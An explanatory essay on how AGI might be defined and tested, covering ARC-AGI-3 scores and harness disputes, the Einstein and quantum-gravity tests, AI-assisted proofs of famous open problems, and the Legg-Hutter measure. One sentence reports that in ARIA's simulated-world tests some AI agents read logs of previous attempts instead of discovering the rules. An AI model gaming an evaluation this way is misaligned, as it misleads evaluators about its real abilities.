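Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They require only prior knowledge that small children have, such as a grasp of objects and simple geometry, and they limit experience to a few examples. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, each example is a pair of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and about five minutes on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

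ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Such scores may partly reflect experience that the ratio ought to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the testers hadn't mentioned them. The foundation concludes that models had probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles.

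### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each task is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required that a million random moves not beat any level after the tutorial.

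The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes to complete it (*a*), compared with a human baseline (*h*):

score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 limits how much an AI can gain from an unexpected shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the tutorial is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last level is worth a third. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

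To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect the baseline.

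A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above what an average person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games. OpenAI would benefit from a low human figure, but this one is plausible given how the foundation chose the games and the baseline.

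The scores below come from 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. The harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.2% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
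| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A model that finished only the tutorial of every five-level game, at the baseline number of actions, would score 6.7 per cent. The best models in March scored far less. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97 per cent or higher, though it gives a single figure per model rather than one for each of the two harnesses.

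### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results for OpenAI's model. The difference between them comes mainly from what the model retains during a game. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning between moves and to summarise long games.

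Astra's best result with the Standard harness came at maximum reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set reasoning effort to "none". So differences in reasoning effort can't explain most of the gap.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

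ARC Prize has good reason to distrust special harnesses. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying some of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. The harness contained human ideas about how to play, which helped only in games they fit. OpenAI's memory features are different, because OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and they contain no advice about the games.

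The 62.7 per cent is the right figure for ranking Astra against other companies' models, but the 99.9 per cent is better for comparing Astra with people, because they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8.

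Astra also learned the games in few moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark".

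### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a milestone but not proof of AGI, and says it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. Learning to play the ARC-AGI-3 games differs from learning to run a shop or calm a frightened child because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

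The benchmark also measures only part of Chollet's ratio. It counts the experience a player gets during a game, but not what the player learned beforehand or how much computing it uses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Using private games that differ from the public ones makes it harder to prepare for the test specifically, but it can't remove the effect of a model's extensive general training.

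ARC Prize designs a harder test whenever a model passes the last one, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target. This may raise the suspicion that ARC Prize will never accept any result as AGI, but it is reasonable to treat failure and success differently here. Before September, anyone who doubted that AI could learn as efficiently as people could point to a whole class of simple games as evidence. Astra's result removes that evidence, so doubters now need a different example.

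### Are people general?

Hendrycks and Chollet both use people as the standard for general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that we feel general only because we don't notice what we can't do.

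Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Chess programs play far better than he does, and writing one is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because humans in general are bad at it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis distinguishes general intelligence from universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. He considers the brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

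The Carlsen example is good evidence that the best human performance can be far below the best possible, but weaker evidence against calling people "general". A general store is called general even though it doesn't sell everything. Hendrycks's definition requires the breadth of an educated adult, which is a large but limited range of tasks. Carlsen also looks better on Chollet's measure. Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves can go through far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, so Carlsen may well have learned more from each game.

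Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the idea of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the AI learns something new. They don't expect one system to have every skill, and would rather use separate systems for tasks such as protein folding and laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem in support, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

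The theorem only weakly supports specialisation, because "every possible problem" includes endless problems with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one system can be good at many of them. The proposal also keeps some of the difficulties it identifies in AGI. It still uses human performance as a threshold, and it does not define what makes a task useful. To measure learning speed, a tester would still have to choose which tasks to include. ARC-AGI-3 is already a test of this kind for one narrow family of tasks.

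### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the view that intelligence runs along a single scale from low to high. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities not found in people.

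This affects what we can infer from a test. If someone can solve hard calculus problems, we can assume they can count the letters in a word, because the two abilities go together in people. We can't assume this about a machine. For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think neither a silly mistake nor an excellent exam result proves whether an AI has general intelligence.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that a system is general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and how often each one comes up. For example, a robot might succeed at 95 per cent of desk tasks and 20 per cent of tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen. The same robot would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time on a test with nine-tenths desk tasks and one-tenth kitchen tasks, but 57.5 per cent of the time if the test were split equally between them.

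But some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of Hendrycks's ten abilities and higher on seven, so its overall score is higher under any weighting that counts at least one of those seven. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with current AI and people.

### Does AGI already exist?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, argues that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and had discussed the question for a year, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego.

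They start with the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, and they think current AI would have satisfied him. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), they argue that AI can do many of the clever things people can do, and that the best systems aren't confined to one kind of problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is straightforward once people "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases".

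On this view, a fair comparison wouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but Henry Molaison, an American, could form almost no lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and had a normal IQ, and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. Hendrycks could reply that Molaison couldn't live independently, which is the kind of impairment his definition is supposed to detect. Both points are correct, because a system without lasting memory can be intelligent and still fall well short of an educated adult.

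The case that AGI already exists has become stronger since the comment appeared in February. Critics could then answer that AI was good only at things it had trained on, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores in March supported them. Astra's results in September made that answer much less convincing. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to Astra itself, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

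*Turing cycles* objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because many people use AGI to mean something much more demanding, such as the standard in OpenAI's charter. Evidence that a machine has broad intelligence isn't evidence that it meets that standard. The author's larger objection is to the question itself.

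Goldfeder and colleagues mention the comment only briefly. They blame confusion over definitions for claims that AGI has arrived, and they deny that language alone is enough for intelligence. They cite a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The test is a fair challenge to any definition that includes physical skills, but it is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues if "human-level" refers to thinking.

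In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives examples of mental work that models still do badly. He said the best models couldn't beat Pokémon, a children's game that takes days to finish, but OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Todd also says that AI is weaker than human experts at leading a company and at original research. These are serious limitations, but most well-educated adults can't do these things either, so they count against AGI only if the definition requires more than Hendrycks's does.

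## Must an AGI answer questions that no human has answered?

Most educated adults never do original research, but some people building AI would require an AGI to do it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed the Einstein test, which involves training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

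Hassabis wants an AGI to have every cognitive ability that people have. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "And I mean all". He also thinks that to benefit humanity, AI will have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve equations and prove existing conjectures. He has made a similar point about Go, the board game that DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered, saying that playing it like a champion is very different from inventing it.

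Sam Altman suggested a harder test for AGI in a live conversation with the physicist David Deutsch on 24 September 2025. As Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts, Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, "figured out quantum gravity" and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* also quotes his condition that the model "really did solve it". Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

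A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things. Physicists have been looking for one for about a century.

### Why Deutsch wants an explanation

Deutsch doesn't think anyone can test for AGI the way engineers test software. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than turning prompts into output. He similarly says that scientists see a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test their guesses, rather than extracting theories from data.

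In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defines a good explanation as one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks had a myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or grief with anger, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the sun for part of the year. Changing the tilt in this explanation would change the seasons it predicts. The tilt also explains why Australia has winter in July, a fact that contradicts the myth.

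The history of relativity shows why a correct output may not be enough. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through it and didn't find one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz rescued the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the expected effect. His formula for the length of a moving object is:

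*L* = *L*₀ × √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *L*₀ is the object's length at rest, *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a metre rule shrinks to 80 centimetres. Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, contains the same formula but needs no ether. In his theory, two observers moving past each other each measure the other's ruler as the shorter one, because they disagree about which events happen at the same time. A tester who checked only the predicted length couldn't tell whether an AI had rediscovered Einstein's theory or Lorentz's.

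So Altman and Deutsch had good reason to ask for more than an answer. But a language model can easily write a convincing story about why it chose a problem, even if an engineer assigned it. People also invent reasons for their choices afterwards. A tester would have to compare the story with the model's instructions and working, and ask the model to apply its explanation to a problem it hadn't seen.

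### Does passing the test prove general intelligence?

The argument for the test is roughly that people are generally intelligent because they can create new explanations. An AI that answers a question someone has already answered may be repeating what it read, but there is no accepted theory of quantum gravity for it to have read. An AI that found the right theory and could explain it would therefore have created a new explanation, so it would be generally intelligent in the way people are.

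The point about repetition is strong, and it explains why so many people use Einstein as an example. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes between finding patterns in data (induction), working out what follows from given assumptions (deduction) and coming up with a new explanation (abduction). It argues that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly improving at deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. Its case study is general relativity, because Einstein had little observational data to find patterns in.

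The inference from one new explanation to general intelligence is weaker, because a narrow system might find the answer by searching. A program could list every possible string of symbols and check whether each one was a valid proof of some theorem. With unlimited time it would prove every provable theorem, but it could do nothing else. Real programs search far more efficiently, but they can be just as narrow. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that nobody considered an AGI, settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that mathematicians had failed to answer for about 60 years.

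Searching is harder in physics, because no program can check a theory of quantum gravity the way a program can check a proof. The theory would have to fit everything physicists already know and predict something new, and testing the prediction might require experiments far beyond present technology. A narrow system is therefore less likely to pass. Physicists might also argue for decades about whether the system had passed. Altman avoided this dispute by assuming that the system really had solved the problem.

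Deutsch could reply that the ability to create explanations isn't narrow, because he believes anyone who has it can in principle understand anything. That may be true of people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about strange intelligence applies to machines. A system that solved quantum gravity might still be very bad at looking after a child. Passing would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but not proof.

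### Does failing the test prove the opposite?

No one has solved quantum gravity, including Einstein, who spent decades looking for a theory that would unify gravity with electromagnetism. Human-level intelligence therefore can't require solving quantum gravity, because then no human would have it.

Hassabis's test, rediscovering relativity, is easier than Altman's, solving quantum gravity, because at least one person has already discovered relativity. Hassabis's test compares a system with the best human performance in the history of physics. Solving quantum gravity would mean outperforming the whole profession over about a century, which is close to DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, although only in one field. The two tests often appear together in discussions of AGI, but a system could pass Hassabis's and still be far from passing Altman's.

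Deutsch doesn't seem to think that an AGI must solve quantum gravity. He accepted doing so as convincing evidence of general intelligence, but he thinks we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, which needn't include any physics. By his criterion, someone does the same kind of thing as a scientist when they decide that a friend is behaving oddly, wonder why, and reject a few explanations before finding a good one. Hassabis comes closer to making scientific creativity a requirement, because he says AI systems fall short of AGI partly because they can't invent hypotheses.

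Defenders of a strict requirement can reply that the test concerns what humans can do as a species, rather than what each person can do. Humans can run a mile in under four minutes, even though very few people ever will. In the same sense, humans can discover relativity and write *The Magic Flute*. Einstein had a human brain, so an AI that could never do what he did would lack an ability that human brains can have.

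This standard is coherent, but it compares a single system with a whole species. Humanity produced one Einstein from a very large number of educated people. To give an AI a comparable chance, testers should let it make many attempts and count the best one, though thousands of copies of one model are probably much more alike than thousands of people are. No individual has ever been both Einstein and Mozart, so an AI that matched humanity as a whole would be far more capable than any human. It makes sense to have a name for such a system, but calling it "human-level" would be misleading.

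### Training a model on old text

To run Hassabis's version of the test, researchers would train a new model only on text written before 1911, then ask it about gravity. That text would give the model a lot of help, because it includes Einstein's special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. It also includes the geometry of curved spaces and astronomers' discovery that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would still have to find the equations that connect the curvature of space and time to matter.

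Testers could check whether the model's equations account for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century and predict that the sun bends passing starlight by about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911. A model that only developed his earlier ideas would probably predict half the correct bending.

Keeping later knowledge out of the model would be difficult. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on example conversations, and modern examples could introduce modern physics. The testers also know the answer, so their questions can reveal part of it. If they ask whether gravity might be a form of curvature, they reveal the central idea, and even if they only ask about gravity, they reveal which problem is worth working on.

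A failure would also be hard to interpret. People had written far less text by 1911 than developers now use to train a leading model, so a model might fail because it was trained on too little text to reason well about anything.

Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to test discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, with candidates such as relativity, evolution and quantum mechanics. Instead of restricting the training text, *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asks a language model to reconstruct the solution. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but a model trained on text about the discovery may still recognise it.

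An invented world avoids that problem, because nobody has written about its laws. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover. In early runs, some agents found logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of working out the rules. For each world in its Albert Benchmark, ARIA reports only the best of three runs, which shows what a model can do but overstates how well it usually does. On a second benchmark, Alloy, it runs each model 50 times to see how much the results vary.

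Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a real discovery too recent for it to know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He argues that science needs a B student who notices and questions what everyone else has missed, rather than an A+ student who can answer everything.

### AI results on open questions

Researchers can also test AI on questions that nobody has answered yet. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had for the first time resolved a fairly famous one, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Much more famous problems followed within six months. Three of them are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

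| Announced in 2026 | Question | Answer claimed | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September, OpenAI | Can a smooth fluid flow break down, according to the Navier–Stokes equations? | Yes, if an outside force acts on the fluid | Clay considers it "apparently" settled |
| 6 October, OpenAI | Hundreds of open problems in mathematics | Various | Many results still untested in mid-November |
| 26 October, OpenAI | Does Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, have a sound mathematical basis? | Yes | Five outside physicists satisfied |
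| 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge | Can the fluid flow break down without an outside force? | Yes | Incomplete because a data file is missing |
| 20 November, Alpöge | Is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, true? | Yes | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used AI heavily for the second fluid result. Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude.

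Few people expected this. Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Famous successes don't show how often AI succeeds, because companies can choose what to announce. A fixed list of problems gives a better measure. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (about 3 per cent) within a fixed budget. OpenAI described the newer model it used for its Navier–Stokes proof as much better at mathematics than Astra, so the rate may have risen since.

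### Who chose the questions?

None of these systems is known to have chosen its own question. OpenAI gave its model all six open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

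The system solved one of the six. OpenAI started with about 100 agents, each a copy of the model working on its own, and increased the number to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and worked for about 88 hours, which adds up to at most 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. By this rough measure, the system's effort was closer to that of a large research group than that of a single mathematician.

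The October release needed less guidance for each problem. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI reports 706 results in them, while an article in Quanta Magazine reports 377, most of which came from a single prompt. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the Quanta article contrasts these results with Alpöge's months of work with Claude.

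Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. He knew a much simpler version of the problem, saw how to combine two ideas in it, and looked for a similar situation in the full problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed a length for a crucial chain of mathematical transformations, a suggestion he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

If Deutsch is right that thinking is mostly about choosing motivations, these results don't demonstrate an important part of it. But that standard may be too strict, since supervisors often give doctoral students their problems and we still consider the students intelligent. An AI also has to make many smaller choices during a long proof, such as which intermediate result to aim for and when to give up on an approach. The results are evidence that AI can make these choices well. They don't show whether it could pick out a question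 that mathematicians would later recognise as important, which is what Hassabis and Wolf want to know.

### Are the answers right?

Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes every step in code, and a computer checks that each one follows from those before it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out that the check covers only the exact statement typed into the computer. Someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the famous problem exactly.

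Volunteers checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day. They compared his theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two tools confirmed that they matched. They also ran the 17 million lines of code through several independently written checkers in case one had a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the resulting certificate as expressing "full confidence" in the proof. These checks provide stronger evidence than mathematicians usually have for a new result.

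On 6 October Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and a colleague showed that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The answer is therefore probably right, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper.

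The paper on Buckmaster and Alpöge's stronger result describes the argument, but a key step depends on numerical data that they hadn't released by 22 November. The Lean expert Kevin Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of the October results.

The Clay Institute will take longer to award its prizes because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in December the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the Riemann prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

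There is also a dispute about how much OpenAI's system depended on human work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system.

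Even if some of the drafts had reached the model, they wouldn't have contained the answer, because the pair were working on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the dispute shows a weakness in using open questions as a test. A few people can be close to answering a question without the public knowing, and only the AI company can check what text its model was given.

### Can anyone explain them?

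Until recently, mathematicians could confirm a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced them usually gave them some idea of why the result was true. With Lean, they can be sure of a result that nobody understands. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but he told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

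Alpöge has the same difficulty with his own result. He published no written proof, and he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His summary of those parts relies on a machine-written account. In a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that the summary "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

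AI-assisted proofs don't have to be like this. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people have digested them. The first is a proof about the Euler equations by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, which people can read and a computer has checked. The Navier–Stokes paper is second because its general strategy is clear but it needs more work to become a properly written proof. The Riemann proof is last because it exists only as code.

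On Deutsch's view, whether a system can explain its answers matters more than whether they are right. The GPT-8 that Altman imagined could tell the story of its discovery, but OpenAI's actual system produced a paper that appears to describe a different proof from the one the computer checked. The system may still have been able to explain its work, since a poor write-up can follow good reasoning, and people have had only a few months to question these systems about their proofs. So far, though, the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results are much better evidence that AI can find answers than that it can explain them.

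### Does mathematics count?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a system can try thousands of arguments and have a computer reject the wrong ones. On Zahavy's account, finding a proof is deduction, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show that AI can make Einstein's kind of jump.

That reply may underestimate what such a proof requires. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied either, it did more than follow rules from given assumptions. Alpöge's account suggests that Claude did, but he is not a neutral judge, and other mathematicians will have to extract the ideas from the code before they can tell whether he is right.

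The Yang–Mills result is the closest AI has come to foundational physics. Yang–Mills theory describes all the fundamental forces except gravity, and physicists already trusted it because its predictions are extremely accurate. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is very different from proposing a new theory. The five physicists who approved the result checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

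Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who calls the proof a very important milestone but doesn't expect it to change how physicists work. The model built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off" because he sees no comparable earlier work to build on. That is a good reason, but Tao's guess about the Riemann hypothesis shows the risk of relying on such forecasts.

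Evidence from experimental science is more limited. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people chose the question and supplied some of the evidence, so we can infer little from the discovery about what Claude could have found alone.

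Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Solving the great unsolved problems would then not guarantee that an AI could do ordinary jobs. It could answer questions that no mathematician had answered in a century and a half, and still fail the employment test for AGI because it couldn't do the work of a competent wedding planner.

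## How could one tell whether intelligence is bounded?

Whether intelligence has a limit depends on how it is measured, so "intelligence is unbounded" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure. For example, a quiz contestant cannot score more than 100 per cent, but there is no limit to how many questions the contestant might answer before the first mistake. Comparisons with people also depend on the measure. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not plan a wedding would be far above people on one measure and below them on another.

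### The Legg-Hutter score

The most general measure of intelligence yet proposed is the Legg-Hutter score. Google DeepMind's researchers had it in mind when they described intelligence as a continuum. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, such as a person or a program, takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

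The score is a weighted sum of the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. *E* is the set of all computable environments, those a program could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

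Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. Real environments would need much longer programs.

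| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.575** | **0.125** |

The generalist scores much higher despite being very bad at chess. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score lower than a very simple program that just records which actions have earned rewards.

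The score can't exceed 1, because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1 and so does the reward in each. No agent can score exactly 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, or exactly 0, because others always give the full reward.

Legg and Hutter capped the rewards so that the sums would be finite, and an average of capped numbers must also have a cap. The score's upper limit therefore comes from that choice and doesn't show that intelligence is bounded. If they had allowed unlimited rewards, the score might have had no upper limit.

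### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with the same weights as in the formula. After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted the observation well. It then works out the average reward across all the environments for every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the course with the highest average. No agent can score higher, because the score is the same average reward that AIXI maximises.

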